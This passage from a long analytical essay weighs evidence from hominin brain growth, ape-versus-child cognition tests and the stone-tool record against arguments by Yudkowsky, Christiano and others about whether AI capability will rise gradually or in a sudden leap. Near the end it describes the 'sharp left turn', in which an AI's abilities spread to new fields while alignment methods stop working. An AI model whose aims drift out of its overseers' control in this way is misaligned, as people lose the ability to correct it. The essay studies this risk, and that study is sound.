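The result for size is hard to take at face value, since braincases plainly grew. The method penalises complicated models, and each lineage has at most six groups to fit, with only two skulls in the earliest. When Hubbe and Harvati removed that group from the Neanderthal lineage, the best-fitting models became those with jumps or movement towards an optimum. They acknowledge that they may have too few groups to test such models properly. Their study is only weak evidence against steady selection, though it is good evidence that these fossils cannot demonstrate it. They suggest that meat-eating and cooking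 may have removed limits that had kept brains small.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, examine the possibility that large brains evolved as a by-product. They compare fossils with a published simulation in which each female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. She uses her brain to learn skills that bring in more energy. Her fertility depends only on her supply of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, so brain size has no direct effect on her fitness. Larger brains still evolve, because genetic changes that alter how the body develops affect the brain and follicles together.

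The simulation reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six *Homo* species by varying only how quickly extra skill stops helping and the mix of challenges that individuals face. For *Homo sapiens*, the mix is 60% solitary struggles with the environment, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% contests between groups. More cooperation produces smaller brains, because individuals can rely on one another's skills.

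The match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers chose the mix of challenges that best reproduced the adult sizes. How the simulated brains evolved toward those sizes is a fairer test, and the results are mixed. If each step lasts 11,500 years, the *Homo sapiens* run takes a realistic 2.8 million years. But Neanderthal brains reach full size within about 1.1 million years, which is much too early, and *Homo habilis* brains fluctuate between 400 g and almost 1,000 g. Brain growth could therefore have been a by-product, but there is little evidence yet that it was.

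### What an expensive brain implies

The adult brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. According to Mahon, the brain of a four- or five-year-old uses over 65% of the child's resting energy. Yudkowsky builds an argument about the returns on this use of energy.

A body can use the same energy for its brain or for something else, such as its immune system. Selection favours shifting energy between them whenever that leaves more descendants, until the last unit used for each brings the same benefit. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its existing work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in the brain's "algorithms", its ways of processing information, made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly,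 people may spend more on lighting after lamps become more efficient.

Suppose, for example, that successive 100 ml additions to a brain raise fitness by 10, 9, 8, 7 and so on, and that the burden of supporting each one lowers fitness by 6.5. The first four additions are worthwhile. If better algorithms add 3 to the benefit of every addition, the first seven are worthwhile. If the algorithms stay the same but food becomes easier to get, reducing the burden to 3.5, the first seven are also worthwhile. The brain grows by the same amount in both cases, and each addition still brings a smaller benefit than the one before.

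The growth of hominin brains therefore suggests that the benefits of a larger brain rose relative to its drawbacks. It doesn't show that returns were constant or increasing, and Yudkowsky himself says that the argument gives us very little quantitative information. But it counts against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, because *Homo sapiens* has only about three times the brain volume of *Australopithecus*.

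More energy for the brain is a serious alternative to better algorithms as an explanation of why hominin brains grew. Meat and marrow are rich foods, cooking makes food easier to digest, and a smaller gut leaves more energy for the brain. This explanation would fit Herculano-Houzel's estimate that apes cannot get enough energy to support more neurons. If diet was the main cause, Yudkowsky's case for improved algorithms is weaker, but the extra brain tissue could still have mattered.

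Social competition would weaken the argument more. Being slightly cleverer than a rival for mates or status can bring a hominin a large reward, even if the extra cleverness helps little with other problems. Yudkowsky accepts this for sexual selection. Tattersall and colleagues doubt that the trend came from social pressures within species, which they would expect to produce smooth growth. That objection is much weaker if Püschel and colleagues are right about growth within species.

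If brains grew as a by-product, their growth would not be evidence that larger brains directly improved fitness. Brains could still be useful under this account, since even in the simulation they provide skills that bring in energy.

The recent past fits Yudkowsky's reasoning awkwardly. Since the late Ice Age, the average human brain has shrunk by about 11% in the figures above, while technology has advanced enormously. Tattersall and colleagues suspect that symbolic thought, which they link to the invention of language, gave better results with less tissue. If so, a better algorithm led to a smaller brain, as Yudkowsky's argument implies it would when more thinking brings little extra benefit. He allows that returns may have levelled off recently.

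The mathematics of selection gives some support to Yudkowsky's earlier point about pace, that the fossils show no sign of steeply falling returns. A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more offspring has about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. If the advantage is only 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If each improvement had brought much less benefit than the one before, evolution would soon have become very slow.

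But elapsed time is a poor measure of how much selection took place. Selection on brains probably intensified as hominins came to depend more on them, so brains could have kept growing at the same pace even if each unit of selection had less effect. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably intensified, but replies that the returns to selection could then have been constant and could hardly have fallen steeply. He is probably right that they didn't fall steeply, but we can't tell from the fossils whether they were constant or fell mildly.

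He also doesn't think size was the main change. He argues that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the process would probably have been much shorter, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. Gingerich's one-generation rates support the premise that size can change quickly. This implies that much of the three million years may have gone into changes in the brain's organisation that leave little trace in a skull, in which case brain volume understates how much had to evolve.

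### Observers arise only where intelligence evolved

All these inferences rely on evidence from a planet where intelligence did evolve. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet will look back on a history in which every necessary step succeeded. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this selection effect in 2012, and Yudkowsky illustrates their main result with locks.

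Many people each have five hours to open five locks. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so nearly everyone fails. The few who open all five spend hardly any longer on the hundred-hour locks than on the ten-hour ones. This is because a lock that usually takes much longer than the time available is about equally likely to open at any moment within that time. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how hard a lock was from how long a successful person took to open it.

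Evolution may have involved similar "hard steps", which usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. On a planet where all of them occur, they should be spread fairly evenly over its history. If there were five in four billion years, the average gap would be about 670 million years, and a particular step would have about a 0.4% chance of taking three million years or less. The passage from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is therefore unlikely to have been a hard step. The origin of complex cells could have required enormous luck, as perhaps could parts of the long evolution of an ape's brain, but the last three million years probably did not.

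This removes one objection to using the hominin record, but it does not show that the intelligence gradient is steep. A change can be easy enough for evolution to make in three million years even if each increase in brain size adds only modestly to ability.

A milder selection effect remains even if no step was hard. We study hominins closely because they led to us. Brains changed at different rates in many lineages, and the lineage that produced scientists was likely to be among the fastest. Its growth rate is therefore probably a poor guide to what evolution usually achieves. Other lineages do not have this bias, and they vary widely. Relative brain size also rose sharply among the ancestors of dolphins, while *Homo naledi* kept a small brain until at least 300,000 years ago.

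Some things that were hard for evolution may also be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved only a handful of times because the intermediate forms are hard to reach. He expects every stage of building intelligence to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, though not necessarily by the same factor. Engineers might, for instance, take 80 years to match *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*, even though the second step took evolution far less time than the first. Yudkowsky would be astonished by this, since human and chimpanzee brains share most of their architecture, but he grants that the fossil record does not rule it out.

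## The gap between chimpanzees and humans

The usual argument for a hard takeoff skips the extinct species and compares humans directly with chimpanzees. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee brain and much the same layout.
2. The two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago.
3. In that time, natural selection could make relatively few genetic changes to the brain.
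4. Humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees.
5. So a modest change to an AI could produce a similar leap in power.

The argument also needs two premises that people often leave unstated, and most of the dispute is about them. The first is that humans owe their power to the abilities of individual minds. If they owe it mostly to knowledge built up over generations, comparing chimpanzees with humans tells us little about what three times as many neurons can do. The second is that AI developers will follow a path like evolution's, on which ability stays unimpressive until shortly before the leap.

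### How small was the step?

Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* scales the timeline of evolution to that of AI research. If brain evolution began 500 million years ago and AI research began in 1955, the seven million years evolution took to get from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence correspond to about one year of AI research. An AI as capable as a chimpanzee probably couldn't double world output, so reaching human level a year later would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure. Alexander admits that the comparison is forced, since there is no reason AI should follow evolution's relative timing.

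A threefold increase in computing power is routine in AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate it triples in eight to ten months. Neurons may be more comparable to a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, than to computing power. Developers usually increase parameters and training data together, and tripling both takes nine times the computing power, or about a year and a half of growth.

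On those figures, training compute tripled about 19 times between 2010 and 2024, and no single tripling turned a feeble system into a dominant one. Yudkowsky's view allows for this. As Alexander explains it, the step from macaque to chimpanzee was as large as the step from chimpanzee to human but changed very little. Likewise, most increases in an AI's size could bring ordinary improvements, while one could transform its abilities. Uneventful steps therefore can't refute the view, but it also doesn't predict which step will matter.

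The premise about genes is harder to check. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters. Most of these differences probably do nothing, and geneticists cannot yet tell how many of the rest affected the brain. Yudkowsky relies on a weaker claim, that selection adds useful genes slowly. Whatever the exact number of changes, he is surely right that our ancestors therefore can't have evolved separate skills for chemistry, metallurgy and every other subject a nuclear engineer has to master.

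### Apes and toddlers on the same tasks

If human power comes from individual minds, people should do much better than chimpanzees when each works on a problem alone. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school, so writing and arithmetic could not help them.

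Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social. In one of them, the participant watched someone solve a simple problem whose solution wasn't obvious, and then tried to solve it. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
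|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking hidden food that changes location | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Locating hidden food by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to obtain hidden food | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Grasping what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

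If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead in both groups of tasks. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, which appear early and help children acquire their other skills. They also mention that the human speciality might instead be understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions, because the children did better on the three causal tasks that did not require handling a tool.

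A child of two and a half has a brain more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, but the children in the experiment did no better overall than the chimpanzees with physical objects. The children's brains were still immature, and human adults would do far better than any ape. The experiment therefore shows where humans first surpass chimpanzees, but not how large the difference becomes.

Some features of the tests may distort the comparison. Participants could score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which would narrow the differences in physical scores. Human experimenters ran all the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that apes in earlier studies did about as well on the social tasks with a partner of their own species as with a human. The apes were also bolder than the children with unfamiliar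 people and objects.

A more serious problem is that the tests may not be sensitive enough. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens also did about as well as great apes. If the tests barely distinguish monkeys from chimpanzees, equal scores for chimpanzees and children are only weak evidence that their abilities are equal.

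### Memory for numbers

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported a task on which a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, outperformed people. Five numerals between 1 and 9 appeared on a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. Ayumu then had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals they covered. According to Science News' *Chimp Champ*, he succeeded about 79% of the time, while university students succeeded 40% of the time.

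However, Ayumu had practised over many sessions, and the students had not practised. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people who practised the task matched him. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, recounts that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson later trained two students to do better than Ayumu. The claim that chimpanzees have the better memory is therefore unfounded, but the task doesn't show an enormous human advantage either.

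Other researchers have tried to measure chimpanzees' working memory, which is how much they can keep in mind while using it. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) conclude that chimpanzees can hold about two items and adult humans about seven, and that chimpanzees perform like children of four or five. Both numbers are open to question. Read first inferred the chimpanzee figure from how the animals crack nuts, and the human figure includes the benefit of memory tricks, without which people hold about four items. On these estimates, humans can hold between two and three and a half times as many items as chimpanzees.

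Another experiment suggests an even smaller gap. Chimpanzees searched a set of boxes and had to remember which ones they had already chosen. The best performers remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*.

Chimpanzees may have more trouble remembering the order in which things appear than where they are. Ayumu saw all his numerals at once, so he could remember a layout. Lind and colleagues (2023) tested great apes' memory for sequences of stimuli. European Scientist's *Learning sequential information separates humans from other primates* describes their hypothesis that humans evolved an ability to remember and process sequences, which language and planning both require. If that is correct, a fairly specific improvement in memory could have made a wide range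 of skills possible.

Learning time may be a better measure than test scores, whose scales are arbitrary. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) describes more than three and a half years spent teaching six chimpanzees, who already knew the order of the numerals 1 to 9, to continue to 19. One, Pal, learned to order two-digit numerals with perfect accuracy. She came to the laboratory on 498 days and would have completed 100,000 to 150,000 trials at the usual rate of four to six 50-trial sessions a day. Six human students and staff did the same task without special training.

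The people had used numerals since childhood, and they had learned to count from a language and a school system that took thousands of years to develop. These advantages may explain some of the apparently enormous difference in learning speed. A fair comparison would require adults without them, who would be very hard to find.

### A difference of degree or of kind?

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi attribute human abilities to a general increase in how much information the brain can take in, hold and process. They see no need to suppose that evolution added a special faculty for language, number or social life. A larger capacity would improve all three at once and let people learn patterns too complicated for an animal with a smaller one.

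A moderate increase in the number of items someone can hold in mind could have a proportionally larger effect on reasoning. Two items can be compared in one pair, four in six pairs, and seven in 21. Going from two items to seven multiplies the items by 3.5 but the possible comparisons by 21. This is only an illustration, since most comparisons are useless.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that human and animal minds differ in kind. They hold that other animals can learn about things they perceive but cannot reason about abstract relations, such as the relation between two relations that an analogy requires. Pigeons and baboons, for example, can learn to give one response to 16 identical icons and another to 16 different ones, but their accuracy drops sharply when there are only a few icons. Penn and his co-authors infer that the animals were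 judging how varied the display was, without the idea of "same" and "different" that a person could apply just as easily to two icons.

The difference between human and animal reasoning may be one of degree rather than kind. In later experiments, a few baboons learned to match pairs of objects by their relation, although it took them many thousands of trials. But an animal that needs so much training for one relation is unlikely to use such reasoning in everyday life, so the practical difference could still be very large.

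Either account could support a hard takeoff. If the gap comes from capacity, developers could cause a leap by making an existing kind of model larger. If it comes from a component that other animals lack, a larger model without an equivalent component might never make the leap, while a new design could make it on existing hardware. The tests of individuals don't settle which account is right, but they suggest that human advantages are uneven, with small gaps on some tasks and very large ones on others.

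### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, accepts that humans are enormously more powerful than chimpanzees but attributes the difference to what evolution was selecting for. Chimpanzees survive and reproduce by finding food and dealing with other chimpanzees, and designing technology, doing science and building up a culture help them very little with this. Simple changes to a chimpanzee's brain might therefore have made it much better at technology, science and culture and still not have spread through the population.

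Selection pressures also change over time. Once circumstances began to reward technological ability, it could improve very quickly because the easy improvements had not yet been made. Someone who looked only at that ability would see a sudden jump, even though fitness, which evolution was selecting for, had risen gradually throughout.

Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection didn't favour such valuable abilities earlier. It favours skills that help an animal reproduce now, not skills that will only be useful to its distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. A person who teaches her neighbours a better way to hunt helps them, but teaching them may not increase the number of children she has.

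Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products but has no sales department. When it finally creates one, its sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The leap is real, but it was possible only because the company had ignored an obvious way to make money for years.

AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time. If a simple change would make a model ten times as useful, someone will probably make it while models are still weak in other respects. If usefulness depends on general reasoning, developers will build it in as early as they can, even if that makes the system slower or more expensive. The first generally intelligent AI would then be well below human level but still very valuable. We should therefore expect many useful intermediate systems, none vastly better than the one before.

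Christiano also argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. He therefore expects gradual progress but doesn't consider it guaranteed, and he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The tests on children and apes give Christiano's reply some support. Herrmann and colleagues based their physical tasks on the problems primates face when looking for food, and selection has favored chimpanzees that solve these problems for millions of years. The chimpanzees did as well as the children on those tasks. They were furthest behind at learning from a demonstration, a skill that matters far more to a human child than to a chimpanzee. His argument would predict this pattern, though a comparison with adults might look different.

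Christiano's reply also limits how much we can learn from the chimpanzee case. Suppose that if intelligence naturally comes in leaps, a gap like this one always appears. If intelligence improves gradually, the gap appears only if evolution had been selecting for something else, and we give that a 50% chance. Seeing the gap then doubles the odds that intelligence comes in leaps, so someone who thought this 25% likely should move to 40%. If the chance that evolution had been selecting for something else was only 5%, the odds would rise twentyfold, and the same person should move to 87%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how plausible Christiano's explanation was before we looked at the gap.

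The explanation works less well for differences between people. John von Neumann's brain was about the same size as an average person's, yet he was far better at mathematics. Christiano answers that his argument still applies, but less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

### Why no other species found the same changes

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out a difficulty. If simple changes would have made other animals much better at acquiring culture, why did none of them evolve those changes? Ngo considers three possible explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important:

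- Selection did not directly favour cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching (45%).
- Those skills are of little use to an animal whose general and social abilities are well below human level (40%).
- They are too complex for such an animal to evolve (15%).

Only the lack of direct selection fits Christiano's account. The other explanations, which have a combined probability of 55%, imply that some abilities become useful or possible only once others are in place. If one of them is right, AI developers could see a sudden improvement even if they had been aiming for it all along.

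A small gain in memory or attention could suddenly make culture much more valuable by helping people copy skills more accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through an average of ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95% the average is 20 people, and at 99% it is 100. A commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others, so skills would become easy enough to pass on one after another, and the value of culture would rise more smoothly. That seems plausible unless the skills depend on each other.

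Ngo also doubts that a lack of direct selection is the full explanation. Language helps only those who have somebody to talk to, and a speaker may lie or a listener may give nothing in return. But animals have evolved other kinds of altruism despite similar problems, often by helping relatives first. If a little culture would have been more useful than these, it should have been able to start in the same way.

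Another commenter objected that "useful" means two different things here. A skill could help greatly in building a civilisation without helping the first animal that had it to reproduce. The objection is a good one and weakens Ngo's point about altruism, but it does not affect the possibility that culture needs other abilities first.

Ngo's second objection is that developers could overlook simple improvements too. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book about the networks' limitations. Developers also don't fully understand how their models work, and may train them on whatever is easiest to measure, hoping that broader abilities will follow. If a good idea becomes more valuable as computing power grows, finding it late would cause a larger jump than finding it early.

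Ngo gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to AI. If the two are independent, Christiano's argument has a 15% chance of holding in full. Progress could still be gradual if the argument holds only in part. Ngo notes that people can do the parts of a job that an AI cannot, so an AI with a serious weakness can still be useful, whereas an animal with one may not survive. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

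*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* more directly challenges the idea that aiming for intelligence makes progress smooth. If ability is pictured as height in a landscape, someone who always walks in the steepest upward direction is more likely to reach a cliff than someone who wanders, so developers who select for intelligence might meet more leaps than evolution did. A commenter replied that evolution may have started selecting for intelligence only recently, and then made continuous progress that was fast only by evolution's standards. In that case, the human example is little evidence about whether cliffs exist.

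Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* also rejects the inference from human evolution to a sudden leap in AI. Evolution produced human minds, which then improved their own capabilities far faster than evolution could. Those who expect such a leap argue that training might similarly produce an AI that learns in a new way, much faster than training can improve it. Pope replies that the analogy depends on AI having no quick way to learn before then, but AI training is already far quicker than evolution.

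### Yudkowsky's response

In a 2021 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees are of so little use because their intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear plant involves many subjects that no ancestor encountered, so natural selection could not have prepared an animal for each of them. Human brains evolved for making hand axes and water pouches and for outwitting other humans, but they turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. People needed new knowledge to do nuclear physics, but their brains did not have to change further.

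On this view, it doesn't matter much that evolution wasn't aiming for technology. A fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a mind that could handle an enormous range of new problems, so such changes must exist, and AI developers could come across one too. Yudkowsky grants that progress towards generality should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it, and he thinks it very plausible that the first general AI will be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he denies that either gives the world years of gradual warning.

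Yudkowsky mainly objects that Christiano explains away the best example of a leap and then returns to gradual progress as the default. He argues that 95% of a design often brings much less than 95% of its effect. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design, but they can't build spacecraft that get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. He finds it oddly specific to expect an AI that is general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to help build something much more powerful during those years. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker systems from having much economic effect.

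Yudkowsky is right that an explanation of the human case is not by itself evidence that AI will progress smoothly. But while the existence of humans shows that a general mind is possible and that evolution could reach one from an ape, it doesn't show that every route to general intelligence has a long useless stretch before it, either. Yudkowsky allows that AI might take a different path, since language models acquire a broad but shallow range of skills by learning from huge amounts of data.

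Christiano replied that improvement by AI should overtake improvement by humans when the two are about equally fast. Culture similarly overtook biological evolution once it became faster. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large increase in programming speed well before any takeoff. Coding assistants have since improved through many useful versions, as he predicted. This is some evidence that AI develops through useful intermediate systems, but it doesn't rule out a later leap.

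Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee example should not count for much. That is reasonable, because each side relies on assumptions that the comparison cannot establish. Yudkowsky has to assume that the leap came from a change in individual minds that made them far more general, and that AI has no useful partial versions of that change. Christiano has to assume that partial versions were possible all along, that evolution missed them only because it was selecting for other things, and that AI developers will find them early.

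Studies of living apes and children can't show which of these is true, but the archaeological record provides evidence on part of the question. If individual minds were the main source of human power, better tools should have appeared soon after bigger or better brains. A long delay would suggest that people had to accumulate something else first.

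## Stone tools, language and accumulated culture

Large brains came long before farming, writing and science. *Homo heidelbergensis*, which appeared about 600,000 years ago, had an average brain only 8% smaller than today's, and our own species has existed for about 300,000 years. Yet nobody farmed until about 11,000 years ago, so *Homo sapiens* lived by hunting and gathering for around 96% of its history. Writing came later, and modern science is only a few centuries old. Brain size alone can't explain this timing, because it hardly changed while human power grew enormously.

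### From the first tools to farming

The four oldest dates in the table come from *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026), a review of the African evidence. Most of the others come from *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025), which dates 103 techniques and customs from when each appears consistently, ignoring isolated early finds.

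| Development | Approximate date (years ago) |
|---|---|
| First known stone tools (Lomekwi, Kenya) | 3.3 million |
| Oldowan tools: sharp flakes struck from a stone | 2.9 million |
| Acheulean tools: hand-axes shaped on both faces | 1.75 million |
| Definite use of fire (possible use from 1.5 million) | 780,000 |
| Stone tools fixed to handles | 500,000 |
| Making fire by striking or drilling | 400,000 |
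| Ornaments | 140,000 |
| Formal burial | 120,000 |
| Engraved abstract patterns | 110,000 |
| Bows and arrows | 65,000 |
| Paintings of recognisable things | 45,000 |
| Farming | 11,000 |
| Number symbols | 6,000 |

Some archaeologists saw the later part of this sequence as a "human revolution", in which modern behavior arose suddenly across the Old World 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, perhaps because of a change in the brain or the origin of language. In Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist William Calvin similarly describes people who had looked like us for 150,000 years and then "finally began acting like us". If a late mutation was responsible, that would be strong historical support for a hard takeoff, because a change too subtle to show in a skull would have transformed what people could do.

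McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, reject this model and argue that the components of modern behavior came together gradually in Africa, over a much longer period, and reached Europe later. Defenders of the revolution also place its origin in Africa, so the dispute is mainly about how abrupt the change was. One defender, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, would accept earlier signs of modern behavior only if they included many patterned objects from sealed layers.

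Colagè and d'Errico's dates mostly support a long build-up. Of their 103 traits, 76 are more than 50,000 years old. Of those 76, 25 appeared between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, almost as many as the 27 that have appeared since. But 17 of the 27 date from between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago, including eyed needles, compound poisons and the first pictures of recognisable things. This cluster is partly a result of how the list divides traits, since it counts seven kinds of picture or carving separately.

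The cluster probably reflects a real burst, and better preservation of recent objects doesn't seem to explain it. Colagè and d'Errico cite a test by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who concluded that the surge in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was genuine. But the burst came after a long build-up and was slow by the standards of a hard takeoff. Even during those 5,000 years, a new trait appeared only about once every 12 generations.

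The absence of earlier symbols is also weak evidence that earlier minds differed from ours. Present-day African foragers have fully modern minds, but Stibbard-Hawkes found that some groups would leave few lasting traces of symbolic behavior, because they move often and use materials that decay.

### Counting the steps in a tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to determine when hominins came to rely on knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. They measured a tool's complexity by counting procedural units, the distinct steps in making it. A 2.6-million-year-old flake from Ethiopia, for example, took three steps to make.

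To find out how complex tools can get without accumulated knowledge, researchers looked at the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stones worked by inexperienced people, and random flaking. These took one to six steps to make. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* reports that hominin tools took two to four steps until 1.8 million years ago and about four to seven from then until 600,000 years ago. After that they took five to 18, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Neanderthal tools took nine to 13 steps, so Neanderthals accumulated technique too.

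Accumulated culture probably began by 600,000 years ago and may have begun earlier. A tool made in five steps could have come from a long tradition, but counting the steps can't establish that. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, also points out that people may have developed complex ropes, nets or wooden structures earlier, and these would have rotted.

Ben-Dor and Barkai set several measures of technology beside brain size and find that they don't move together:

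- The number of manufacturing steps stayed almost flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose.
- The length of cutting edge that toolmakers got from each gram of stone rose sharply between Oldowan times and the Middle Palaeolithic, the period of the Neanderthals, and then levelled off.
- Blades became narrower and thinner from the Middle Pleistocene, several hundred thousand years ago, to the present geological period.
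- The greatest distance over which people moved stone rose about a hundredfold, to several hundred kilometres.

How quickly technology advanced therefore depends on the measure. The number of manufacturing steps is the most useful measure here, because we can compare it with the two bursts of brain growth. By the rough figures used earlier, each burst enlarged the brain by a little over 80%. The most complex tools took four steps to make before the first burst, seven after it, and 18 after the second. That looks like a steepening intelligence gradient, in which the same proportional increase in brain size yields larger and larger gains.

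However, the later figure includes tools that people made long after brains had stopped growing. One of the most complex, a blade from Finland, is only about 10,000 years old. Brain growth and accumulated knowledge both contributed to the later tools, and the counts don't show how much each contributed.

They may also have driven each other, through the kind of feedback Püschel and colleagues suggested. In the version Key describes, better tools also provided the richer food that a larger brain needed. Ben-Dor and Barkai accept that culture amplified such changes but doubt that it set their direction. They prefer their own hypothesis, that hunters killed off the largest animals and later generations then needed better weapons and planning to catch smaller, faster prey. Their review uses this hypothesis as a worked example but does not test it.

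### How copying becomes accumulation

Many animals learn from one another, but their traditions rarely build up. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence that chimpanzees have accumulated improvements beyond tools with three parts. It lists conditions that researchers think accumulation requires, including accurate copying, teaching, invention, and large, well-connected populations. A small change in any of these can determine whether a population loses knowledge or accumulates it.

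Suppose a group invents two new techniques in each generation for every 100 it already has. Four young people try to learn each technique, and each of them fails 40% of the time. A technique dies out only if all four fail, which happens in 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of cases. The group therefore loses techniques slightly faster than it invents them. If better teaching cuts the failure rate to 35%, the group loses only 1.5% of its techniques in each generation, and the total grows. Adding a fifth learner instead, with the failure rate still at 40%, cuts the loss to 1%.

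| Learners per technique | Each learner's failure rate | Techniques lost per generation | Techniques after 400 generations (10,000 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 2.6% | 11 |
| 4 | 35% | 1.5% | 730 |
| 5 | 40% | 1.0% | 4,900 |

As in Fermi's reactor, the outcome depends on whether a multiplication factor is above or below one. A smooth improvement in learning can raise the factor above one, but growth may still be slow. In the second row, the number of techniques takes about 3,500 years to double. The example also leaves out a feedback in which new techniques may feed more people, who then provide more learners and inventors, so that growth speeds up.

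By the same arithmetic, a population that shrinks or breaks up can lose more knowledge than it gains. This is one reason Ben-Dor and Barkai doubt that culture drove human evolution, since copying doesn't guarantee that gains will exceed losses for two million years. It also means two groups with equally good brains could have very different technologies.

Language presumably helped people copy one another more accurately, but nobody knows when it began. Key cites experiments in which teaching, especially with speech, helped people pass on stone toolmaking. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people could hardly have learned to make late Acheulean tools, or to glue stone points to wooden shafts, just by watching.

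Colagè and d'Errico applied this reasoning to all 103 of their traits. They and outside experts judged the simplest way of teaching that could have passed each one on, from watching at a distance to explaining a task without performing it. They conclude that hominins could explain things openly by 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and some speech, and that the period between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. Key raises the possibility that even the first hand-axes required language, which would put the origin of language more than a million years earlier. These dates rest on judgements about how hard tools are to learn, so they can't be independent evidence that language caused the later advances.

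### Did culture remove a bottleneck?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods for keeping its aims in line with ours stop working. People who expect this often cite the leap that humans made.

Pope argues that culture caused this leap by removing a bottleneck that AI training does not have. On his account, an animal's knowledge disappears when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation. He supposes that evolution makes one update per 20-year generation, while a brain makes two small updates every second, or about 1.2 billion in the same period. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture should accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Human brains could then have improved smoothly throughout, with little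 effect until culture began to store what people learned.

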